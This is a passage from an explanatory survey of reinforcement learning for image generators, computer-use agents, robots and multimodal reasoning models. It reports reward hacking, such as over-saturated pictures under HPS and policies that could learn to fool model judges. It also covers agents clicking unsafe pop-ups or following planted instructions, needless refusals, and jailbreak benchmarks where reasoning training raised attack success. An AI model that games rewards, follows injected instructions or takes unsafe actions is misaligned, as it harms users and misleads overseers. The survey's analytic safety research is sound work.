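| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
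| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With this many pairs, HPS's result is indistinguishable from guessing. Grounding DINO and ORM gave tied scores on more than 70% of the pairs. When their scores differed, they were usually right, so their main weakness is that malformed objects rarely change their scores.

The researchers also added a reward of their own, ArtifactReward. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the reward. An automatic procedure rewrote the question several times based on the model's errors on about 200 labelled examples.

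Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from those examples. If they overlapped, the accuracy of 0.80 is probably too high, and the comparison with the other rewards is unfair because those weren't tuned on this material. The procedure changed only the wording of the question, which limits how closely it could fit particular pictures. Establishing the size of ArtifactReward's advantage would still require a test on new pairs.

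### A realism score that rose under a flawed reward

The researchers also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate pictures.

| Janus-Pro model and reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall WISE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, no training | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
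| 7B, HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

For the smaller model, HPS alone raised the realism score, although Hong and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as unrealistic and over-saturated. The untrained model may have been so weak that the gain in clarity outweighed the unnatural colours. The larger model started from a higher level, and HPS lowered its realism.

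The benchmark may also overlook some of the faults, so a higher WISE score can't rule out reward hacking. Training with HPS slightly lowered the smaller model's faithfulness on EvalAlign, from 0.764 to 0.757, while WISE showed a clear gain in realism. Training with Grounding DINO lowered the automatic aesthetic score tracked during training, but GPT-4o's aesthetic rating rose from 0.379 to 0.440.

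Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism scores at both sizes and lowered aesthetic scores. The researchers expected this trade-off because the pictures had less exaggerated colours. But if GPT-4o gives high aesthetic ratings to over-saturated pictures, the benchmark shares part of HPS's bias, and the lower aesthetic scores may reflect an improvement.

Much of this doesn't show in the overall score, which weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. WISE, EvalAlign and the third benchmark in the study all use models as judges, as ArtifactReward does. Ratings from people would show whether ArtifactReward made the pictures look more real or only made them score better with model judges.

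### KL penalties and combined rewards

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training the same model with and without it. They measured quality on a separate set of varied prompts, using ImageReward and the image-quality model DeQA.

| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% objects, 59% text | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects, no KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
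| Objects, KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty preserved almost all of the image quality with little or no loss of accuracy, though training took longer. It also kept the pictures varied, which these scores don't measure. When the researchers trained on PickScore without a penalty, quality scores stayed high, but the model produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise. Some prompts still led to reward hacking even with the penalty.

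*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with the penalty. Stable Diffusion 3 reached 91% text accuracy when trained without it, but only 80% with it. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty and to only 21.84 with it. Both studies can be right, because the effect depends on the weight of the penalty and the length of training. Mao and colleagues say that a large weight restricts learning, while a small one fails to prevent hacking. Their runs lasted about 1,000 steps, which may have been too short for the penalised version to catch up.

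Developers often combine rewards so that each measures some of what the others miss. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) trains its generator with Flow-GRPO, using one reward model for visual quality and another for agreement with the prompt. The rewards are hard to balance. When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a text-recognition reward, text accuracy reached 91%, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's score.

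Combining rewards is difficult partly because their scales differ. If preference scores in a group range from 0.28 to 0.30 and detector scores from 0 to 1, the detector scores dominate the sum. Multi-GRPO, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, computes a separate advantage for each reward before adding the advantages together. A reward with a small range then still affects training, but tiny differences in preference scores can also become strong training signals. No combination of rewards can penalise a fault that all of them miss, such as the malformed objects under HPS and Grounding DINO.

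### Comparing pictures in pairs

*Pref-GRPO* attributes much of the reward hacking in image training to tiny differences between reward scores. If four similar pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them advantages of -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. The paper calls this an illusory advantage. In its experiments, this kind of training with HPS as the reward pushed pictures towards over-saturated colours.

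Their remedy uses a reward model to compare every pair of pictures in the group, and rewards each picture by the share of its comparisons that it wins. They report a gain of 5.84 percentage points on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, and less reward hacking.

The explanation is incomplete, however. In the example, a consistent ranking gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation too, and the resulting advantages are exactly the same as before. Win rates do limit the influence of one unusually high score. They may also be more reliable, because it is easier to say which of two similar pictures is better than to give each an exact score. But a consistent ranking always produces advantages of the same size, even when the pictures hardly differ. Win rates also would not remove a shared bias, so a comparison model that prefers vivid colours would still reward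 them.

### Training the reward model against reference pictures

Mao and colleagues update the reward model during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average score of the generator's pictures with that of high-quality reference pictures. If the generator's pictures score higher, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and train the reward model to score the reference pictures higher. The generator keeps learning from the updated scores.

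With PickScore as the starting reward, Adv-GRPO scored 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO. Twelve expert evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence than a model's rating, but the paper lists Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty separately, so the evaluators apparently compared Adv-GRPO with the version without one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty.

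A fixed text-recognition program can't learn in this way, so for text the researchers added a reward for similarity to a reference picture. The generator matched Flow-GRPO's text accuracy of 91%, and evaluators preferred its aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons.

The researchers also replaced PickScore with DINO, a general vision network, and trained a small scoring layer on top of it. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the resulting pictures to those of the untrained model's pictures in 72.4% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose only from 59% to 69%, because this reward doesn't measure spelling.

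The reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image. Adv-GRPO therefore rewards the model being trained for resembling Qwen-Image's output, including any faults the two models share. Changing the reference pictures also let the researchers shift the model towards anime and science-fiction styles.

### Less noise during training

Other methods change the sampler. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that a deterministic sampler is random only in its starting noise, while Flow-GRPO's version adds noise at every step. This makes it harder to tell which step led to the reward. G²RPO, which Liu, He and Li describe, adds noise at just one randomly chosen step and keeps the others deterministic. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids converting to a noisy sampler altogether.

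These methods can make training more efficient by assigning credit more accurately, but they don't correct the reward. If HPS favours saturated colours, a better sampler may simply help the model learn them faster. Samplers therefore complement the other remedies. Of these, the KL penalty is the simplest to add, and there is good evidence that it works when developers tune it carefully. A fault that the reward does not detect needs a new reward, such as ArtifactReward.

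### Rewards for safer pictures

Rewards can also discourage sexual or violent pictures, but a crude penalty may damage the generator. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) first tried rewarding pictures for being unlike an unsafe prompt. The average unsafe score for its nudity prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from a reference set, worsened from 91 to 167. A model can earn this reward by drawing almost anything unrelated to the prompt.

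Their alternative uses a network that turns texts and pictures into vectors, with matching ones pointing in similar directions. They subtract the average vector of unsafe descriptions from that of safe ones to get a safety direction $v$. For an unsafe prompt with vector $z$, the reward measures how well the picture matches

$$z'=\frac{z+0.5\,v}{\lVert z+0.5\,v\rVert}$$

When a prompt asks for a nude person, a safer picture that keeps the rest of the request then receives more reward. On the same nudity prompts, the unsafe score fell to 0.002 and FID rose only to 99.

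The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts about nudity and 7,100 ordinary ones. They tested two versions on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures.

| Model | Nude body parts detected | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 646 | 48.9% |
| Safe and unsafe descriptions | 31 | 18.1% |
| Unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.4% |

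The paper's abstract reports 15 detections and a rate of 18.07% together, but the two figures come from different versions. A developer who measured only nudity would have chosen the version with the fewest nude pictures, but that version did worse on other harms, and its harassment rate rose from 37.5% to 39.6%.

The effect on ordinary prompts is mixed. The main version's GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because its training included similar prompts. Training on nudity prompts alone gave a score of 44.1%. On everyday captions, the pictures matched the prompts about as well as before, but FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own pictures and argue that FID is a poor measure of visual quality. The change in FID does show that safety training altered ordinary pictures too.

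*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small policy to intervene during generation. At regular intervals, the system estimates the final picture from the noisy one, and a safety probe scores the estimate. The policy then chooses a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly to remove unsafe features from the next step. It is rewarded for lowering the unsafe score and penalized for large interventions or for moving far from the original picture. At the end, it also receives a reward for safety, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt.

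Han and Lee report that their method is safer than earlier ones on both ordinary and adversarial tests, and that it preserves quality and agreement with the prompt. The penalty for intervening should protect harmless prompts, because the policy loses reward if it changes a safe picture. But for an unsafe prompt, the rewards for safety and for agreement with the prompt conflict. The probe learned from two existing detectors, so the policy may miss whatever they miss. Anyone who has the generator's files could also run it without the policy, whereas Kumar's method changes the generator itself.

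Bias is harder to score because it often appears only across many pictures, such as a hundred portraits of doctors that include no women. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier project, *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, that used a fairness reward calculated over a distribution of pictures. Preference training could work against fairness if it makes a model draw nearly the same picture every time, as it did in Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty.

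### Rewards for video

A video can fail even when each frame is good, for instance if a ball changes size or passes through a wall. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses reinforcement learning to make motion more consistent and physically plausible. Liu and colleagues suggest that object detectors and trackers could provide simple rewards for this, but expect developers to need more advanced reward models.

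Video rewards also have to balance realism, smoothness and coherence. A reward for smoothness alone could favour videos in which almost nothing moves. Generating a video takes far more computation than generating an image, so finding such loopholes by experiment is computationally intensive.

One response is to give feedback before the video is finished. Euphonium, a method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, scores unfinished videos with a reward model and steers each denoising step toward a higher score. Training converged 1.66 times as fast. Because the reward model directly influences every step, any bias it has can affect the whole video during generation.

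## Agents that act on screens and robots

A computer-use agent is a vision-language model that operates a computer or phone through its screen. It outputs actions, such as clicks, and each one changes the next image the model receives. For a robot, the images come from cameras and the actions move an arm or a wheeled base. Unlike a wrong answer about a chart, which a person can ignore, a wrong action may delete a file or break a glass before anyone can respond.

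Suppose a user asks an agent to make a laptop lock its screen after five minutes. The agent works in a loop:

1. A control program takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, along with the instruction and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes some brief reasoning and an action, such as a click at certain coordinates to open the settings.
3. The control program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
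4. The loop repeats while the model finds the privacy page and picks "5 minutes" from a menu. It ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a step limit.

Screenshots take up a lot of the model's input. Jung, Lu and colleagues (*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, 2026) keep the three latest as images and reduce older steps to text. If a warning appeared ten steps ago, the model has only its own notes about it.

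Imitation can work well here, but the results depend heavily on the examples. Jung and colleagues tested UI-TARS 7B, an open screen agent, on OSWorld, a benchmark that sets tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop and scores the results with programs written for each task (*OpenForgeRL*, 2026). SFT on 22,500 recordings of people using computers lowered the agent's success rate from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. SFT on 93,000 recordings of another model, Kimi K2.5, raised it to 45.0%. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained that model with joint reinforcement learning on text and images.

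In reinforcement learning, a checker usually scores each attempt only at the end. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a version of GRPO that divides each attempt's advantage by its number of steps instead of by the standard deviation. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5, and each action in a 20-step success gets 0.025. Without the division, a 40-step attempt would count twice as much as a 20-step one. All actions in an attempt still get equal credit, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is rewarded as much as the click that completed the task.

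### Harm that the final state doesn't show

A program can score the screen-lock task by reading the lock delay after the agent finishes and giving a reward of 1 if it is 300 seconds. If the agent had also clicked "Allow" on a pop-up requesting remote control of the laptop, just to get rid of it, the lock delay would still be 300 seconds. The attempt would get full reward, and training would make that click more likely.

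A better program could also check that remote access is still off. It would miss an agent that turned remote access on and later turned it off again, or one that typed a password into a fake login page. Kang and colleagues therefore check for hazards after every step. Their reward for a benign task with a hazard in it is

$$r(\tau)=r_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal{H}\big]$$

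where $\tau$ is the whole attempt, $r_c$ is the ordinary score for completing the task, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a list of forbidden events. One forbidden event makes the product 0, whatever happens afterwards. An agent that gives up also earns nothing, because $r_c$ is 0.

The table compares this check with two others on the attempt that included the "Allow" click.

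| Check | What it examines | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, at the end | Settings and files | Full reward | Misses temporary harm and anything it doesn't test |
| Judge model | The actions and their screenshots | Depends on whether the judge notices the click | Can misread a screen or accept a false success |
| Program, at every step | Each state and action | No reward | Detects only the listed hazards |

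Programs give precise scores but take a lot of work to write. *OSReward* (2026) notes that people have had to write one for each task, and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome. The programs can also be wrong, so Kang and colleagues test each of theirs on the starting state, a correct result and several near misses, and keep it only if the correct result alone gets full marks. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes wrong reference answers and scoring errors in WebArena, a widely used browser benchmark, which the developers corrected before running their own tests.

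On physical phones, a program usually can't read an app's internal state, so the same developers use five vision-language models as judges. Each model reads the instruction, all the actions and all the screenshots, and the majority decides. The verdict matched that of human experts on 92.8% of 666 attempts. That is accurate enough to compare agents, but about 48 verdicts were wrong, and a policy trained against these judges could learn to cause more of these errors.

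### A system trained on phones and desktops

Qwen-UI-Agent, which Alibaba released in July 2026, operates phones, desktops and browsers. Its main version has 27 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers trained the agent with two kinds of reinforcement learning.

The first stage scores single actions. It rewards an action for being the right kind, such as a click, and for having accurate details, such as its position. It penalizes repeating earlier actions and making mistakes with sensitive operations. This stage targets errors that recur across apps, such as declaring success before pressing "Save". GLM-5V-Turbo's developers similarly trained the model on small tasks such as finding a button.

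The second trains on whole tasks with GRPO. Other models wrote about 10,000 tasks, each with a program that gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the final state. Up to 10,000 simulated devices ran at once, and some attempts took more than 100 turns. Tasks that the agent sometimes solved received most of the attempts. Tasks it had never solved received a few attempts each, and more once it began to succeed.

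The table compares the result with Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen-UI-Agent | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | Simulated phones | 82.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileWorld-Real | Physical phones, 409 tasks | 92.2% | 84.7% |
| WebArena | Websites | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| OSWorld-v2 | Long desktop tasks, fully completed | 13.9% | 20.6% |

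These scores also reflect SFT, the merging of several specialised models, and the agent's ability to type commands instead of clicking, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. MobileWorld-Real is Alibaba's own benchmark, and the panel of judges scores it.

On the long desktop tasks, the agent earned 40.0% of the available partial credit but finished only 13.9% of the tasks. Many attempts therefore left the work partly done, which can be worse for a user than no attempt, for instance if the agent has moved half of a folder's files.

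Direct commands also make step-by-step checks harder. They made up 40.7% of the agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified, and the agent issued 39.6% of its actions in batches that run without a pause for a new observation. A judge that uses screenshots may have only the state before and after a batch. The agent can ask the user to confirm before a payment or another consequential step, but this safeguard works only if the model identifies the step as consequential.

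### How often screen agents fall for hazards

Kang and colleagues tested several agents on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's request is harmless but the situation makes carrying it out risky. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent causes the harmful outcome. The researchers also trained an agent, SCOPE, from the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Agent | OSWorld tasks completed | Attack success rate |
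|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 73.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | 97.7% |
| ComputerRL | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after SFT on ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 93.3% |
| SCOPE after SFT on ordinary and safety examples | 49.7% | 33.7% |
| SCOPE after further reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 35.7% |

Skill at computer tasks did not make agents safe. Qwen3.7-Plus completed the most tasks but still caused harm in 95% of the risky ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from 2025, so its result may not apply to newer commercial agents.

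SCOPE's safety came from supervised fine-tuning on 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 examples in which an agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. The hazards included deceptive pop-ups, misleading on-screen text, imitation websites, exposed passwords and instructions planted in documents. Reinforcement learning then raised task completion by 4.5 points but lowered safety by 2 points.

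That last step used 961 ordinary tasks and rewarded agents only for completing them. Kang and colleagues used the hazard checks to select examples for SFT, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore evidence that a limited amount of ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase safety training. They didn't test whether rewarding agents for avoiding hazards would make them safer, but they could do so with the 914 hazard tasks they had already built.

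The 81 refusals account for most of the improvement:

| Examples used in SFT | OSWorld tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 33.3% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 33.7% |

SCOPE may thus have learned mainly to stop when a situation looks risky. OS-BLIND gives the same credit to an agent that finishes the task safely, one that refuses and one that fails by accident, but a user with a harmless request wants the task finished safely. SCOPE's OSWorld score shows that it doesn't refuse everything, but OSWorld tasks contain no planted hazards, so its rate of needless refusals in risky settings is unknown.

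These rates also don't cover harmful requests or separate misleading text from other dangers. Kang and colleagues mention another benchmark, OS-Harm, which includes both deliberate misuse and planted instructions. They also describe defences that leave the agent unchanged. MirrorGuard corrects unsafe reasoning before the agent acts on it, and ProjGuard monitors the agent's attempt and runs a corrective program when it detects a risk.

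### Rewards for waiting until the evidence is sufficient

An agent can also fail by acting before it knows enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model must gather visual evidence and decide when to answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely.

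If the agent now guesses cup 4, it will be right half the time. When it is right, a reward for the final answer reinforces the guess as strongly as an answer based on lifting another cup. When it is wrong, training also discourages the two sensible earlier lifts. Lifting another cup would still get more reward on average, but the difference may be small for an agent that often misreads what it finds.

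The researchers' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses the fact that the simulator knows the rules of the game:

1. The simulator lists every possible hidden answer with its starting probability.
2. After each observation, it removes the answers that the observation rules out and rescales the rest. The result, the exact posterior, is what a perfect observer would believe.
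3. A program called the teacher compares the value of answering now with the expected value of another look.
4. The agent's reward depends on how likely the teacher would be to take the same action.

In symbols,

$$b_t(\theta)=\frac{p_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'\in\Theta_t}p_0(\theta')}\ \text{ for }\theta\in\Theta_t,\qquad R_t=\log\pi^*(u_t\mid b_t)$$

where $\theta$ is a possible hidden answer, $p_0$ its starting probability, $\Theta_t$ the set of answers that the observations still allow, $b_t$ the posterior, $u_t$ the agent's next action and $\pi^*$ the teacher. With two cups left, lifting either one earns 0 and answering "cup 4" earns -7.42, even if the cylinder is there. Training compares several possible actions at the same point in the game, so a bad guess no longer counts against the lifts before it.

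Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on a set of games, then tested them on new versions of those games (HiddenGames), on pictures visible only through a small moving window (Pro-Worlds), and on searches in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
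|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| PPO, final answer and a judge of stated beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

The models improved because they gathered more evidence before answering. On the three tests, the share of episodes in which they had enough evidence when they answered rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74% after RLVB. With the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than the untrained ones.

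The models also wrote notes listing the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the notes listed several answers, the models still answered on 3% to 68% of turns before RLVB, depending on the model and test, and on 0.1% to 2.2% after it. The reward did not depend on the notes. Also rewarding accurate notes did not improve accuracy, and in one comparison the RoboQuest score fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. On HiddenGames, when that model's notes named a single answer but the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time.

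By the end of training, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups contained no successful attempt and so gave it nothing to learn from. Lucky guesses may therefore not be the main reason it did so badly. RLVB gives feedback at every step, which would help even in a game where guessing couldn't succeed.

RLVB also left the models' reading of images unreliable. The share of episodes in which a model had sufficient evidence but answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%, mostly because the models gathered the evidence and then misread it. The method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer, which is feasible for a task with cups but not for most tasks on a user's computer.

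### Robots and limits on harm

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it to imitate demonstrations, many of which people record by steering a robot remotely. Some then add preference training or reinforcement learning. Exploration is riskier for a robot than for a text model because a bad movement can hurt someone or break something. Physical trials are also expensive.

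Constrained training keeps harm separate from the task reward. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

For a robot that carries a glass across a kitchen, the reward $r_t$ could be 1 on delivery and the cost $c_t$ could be 1 for each collision. SafeVLA brought limits on such costs into reinforcement learning for vision-language-action (VLA) models. Most methods of this kind enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the cost.

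The limit applies to an average, so if $d$ is 1, a robot that has one collision on every trip meets it, and so does a robot that has no collisions on 95 trips and 20 on each of the other five. *VLSA* (2025) makes a related criticism, that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and gives no explicit guarantee once the robot is running. Its alternative is to add a layer that enforces explicit safety constraints on the robot's actions, which requires no training.

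*ShieldVLA* (2026) instead changes the training by adding a second network, a safety critic, to estimate from the camera images whether the robot is still in a region from which it can stay safe. The policy learns to do the task inside that region and to recover near its boundary. If the robot holds the glass close to the edge of a table, training would reward moving the glass back before continuing, so the policy doesn't have to trade safety against speed at every step.

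Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this method lowered the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The reduction in cost is relative, so a robot that was very unsafe before could still be unsafe. The safety critic learns from scores that a vision-language model assigns using a rubric, so if that model misses a hazard, the critic may learn to treat it as safe.

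*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids risky real-world trials by training a policy on a video model's predictions. The model predicts what the camera would show after each action, and the system uses the prediction to estimate progress and collision risk. Mistakes during this training cause no real collisions, but the policy may learn to rely on movements whose dangers the video model fails to predict.

Benchmark scores can't establish how often a physical robot would hit a person. Simulation differs from hardware even for phones, which are much simpler than robots. When Alibaba's developers reviewed every failure of Qwen 3.7 Plus on physical phones, they traced 52% of them to conditions that simulators rarely include, such as unexpected pop-ups, ambiguous pages and controls that need fine adjustment.

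## How reasoning training changes refusals and risk awareness

Reasoning training can change the refusals a model has already learned, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the refusals, and rewards for reasoning do nothing to preserve the refusals.

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, tested 11 multi-modal reasoning models on five safety benchmarks. For seven of the models, they also tested the base model from which the developers had started. The benchmarks measure two different abilities:

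- **Resistance to attacks.** FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreaKV contain prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. FigStep puts the harmful request in the picture instead of the text. MM-SafetyBench pairs malicious questions with related pictures, and JailBreaKV tests whether tricks that work on text models also work on multi-modal ones. Here, the attack success rate counts harmful answers instead of harmful actions.
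- **Risk awareness.** In SIUO, the picture and the text are each harmless, but together they point to a danger. One picture shows a large pile of hamburgers, and the user plans to eat them all within 24 hours on a live stream and asks for an advertising slogan. MSSBench asks similar questions in both safe and unsafe situations. On these two tests, a higher score is safer.

A model that refuses whenever it detects a suspicious word may resist many attacks and still write the slogan.

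### Weaker resistance to attacks

The table shows the change in attack success rate from the base model, in percentage points. The training column lists the method each model's developers describe.

| Model | Base model | Training | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | SFT | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 |
| Mulberry | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | SFT | +11.6 | +26.3 | +7.5 |
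| LlamaV-o1 | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | SFT | +3.6 | +15.5 | +7.9 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | SFT, then reinforcement learning | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 |
| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reinforcement learning | +3.5 | +2.0 | +6.1 |
| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | Reinforcement learning | +0.8 | +0.5 | -3.2 |

The average rise is 11.5 points, or 8.4 without LLaVA-CoT. The base models were not safe either. Their attack success rates on FigStep already ranged from 55.8% to 80.4%.

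Lou and colleagues had no base model to compare with each of the other four models. Among all 11 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate on each test, although attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time on FigStep. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest rate on FigStep, at 89.8%.

### Noticing danger in context

Lou and colleagues report that long reasoning can improve risk awareness. Their clearest case is Kimi-VL-Thinking, which scored 35.9% on SIUO, 10.9 points higher than its base model. In one example, the base model answered directly and missed a risk that the reasoning model found after examining the details.

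This improvement was unusual. Mulberry gained 0.6 points on SIUO, MM-Eureka stayed level, and the other four models lost between 3.0 and 12.6 points. The paper also lists LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka among the models that improved on risk awareness, but its results barely support this. MM-Eureka improved on neither test, and LMM-R1 gained 0.7 points on MSSBench but lost 3.0 on SIUO. SIUO has only 167 prompts, so Kimi-VL-Thinking's gain amounts to about 18 responses.

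Average scores on MSSBench barely changed, but the individual scores behind those averages shifted a lot. The next table covers the benchmark's chat questions. People judged whether the model helped without refusing needlessly in safe situations, and whether it identified the risk in unsafe ones.

| Model | Safe situations handled correctly | Unsafe situations handled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
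| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 85.6% | 22.1% | 53.9% |
| LlamaV-o1 | 59.3% | 47.0% | 53.2% |
| Mulberry | 81.3% | 35.0% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 94.3% | 12.3% | 53.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 91.7% | 8.7% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 83.3% | 23.7% | 53.5% |

LlamaV-o1 identified more than twice as many dangers as its base model but handled far fewer safe situations correctly. LLaVA-CoT changed in the opposite direction. Both ended with almost the same average as the base model because gains in one area offset losses in the other. Mulberry and Kimi-VL-Thinking improved on balance. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) describes the same conflict in safety training, where broad refusal patterns can also discourage legitimate help.

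MSSBench also includes tasks for a household robot or similar agent. In these tasks, Kimi-VL-Thinking, LLaVA-CoT and LlamaV-o1 identified none of the unsafe situations, so the extra caution in conversation did not carry over to instructions to act.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Attack success rose by an average of 18.1 points in the three models trained by SFT alone, 1.6 points in the two trained only with rule-based rewards, and 11.6 points in the two trained with both. This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning is not the main cause of the increase.

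The comparison is still weak evidence that reinforcement learning is safe. The SFT and reinforcement learning groups have no base model in common, and their training data differ too. The three SFT models share a base model, yet their increases on FigStep range from 3.6 to 29.0 points, so the training examples or how developers used them must matter a great deal. The reinforcement learning group also has only two models. MM-Eureka's change of 0.8 points on FigStep is four prompts out of 500, while LMM-R1 became slightly less safe on all three attack tests.

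In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless attribute the problem to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without regard to safety. They report that on HADES, another attack test, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision. This rise is much larger than any that Lou and colleagues found for the same model.

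Part of the difference may come from how attack success is measured. Ghosal and colleagues sample three responses to each prompt and count the attack as successful if any of them contains harmful content, in either the reasoning or the answer. If each response had an independent 30% chance of containing harmful content, the reported rate would be 66%. Including the reasoning can also raise the rate for models that write it out, because harmful content there counts even if the answer contains none.

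The six models they tested don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because two of them, LLaVA-CoT and LlamaV-o1, learned to reason by imitation. LlamaV-o1 was the most vulnerable of the six on two of the tests. The researchers also found that inserting a short safety reminder early in the reasoning lowered R1-Onevision's rate to 5.7%, so the training had made refusals less likely without removing the model's ability to refuse.

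A fair test would train three copies of one vision-language model on the same questions. One copy would learn from another model's written solutions, a second from rewards, and a third from its own correct responses by SFT. The third copy would show whether any harm comes from imitation itself or from imitating another model's text. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on vision-language models under controlled conditions, but it measures reasoning accuracy. No similar study of multi-modal safety appears to exist yet, so the closest evidence comes from text models.

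### Why verifiable rewards might preserve refusals

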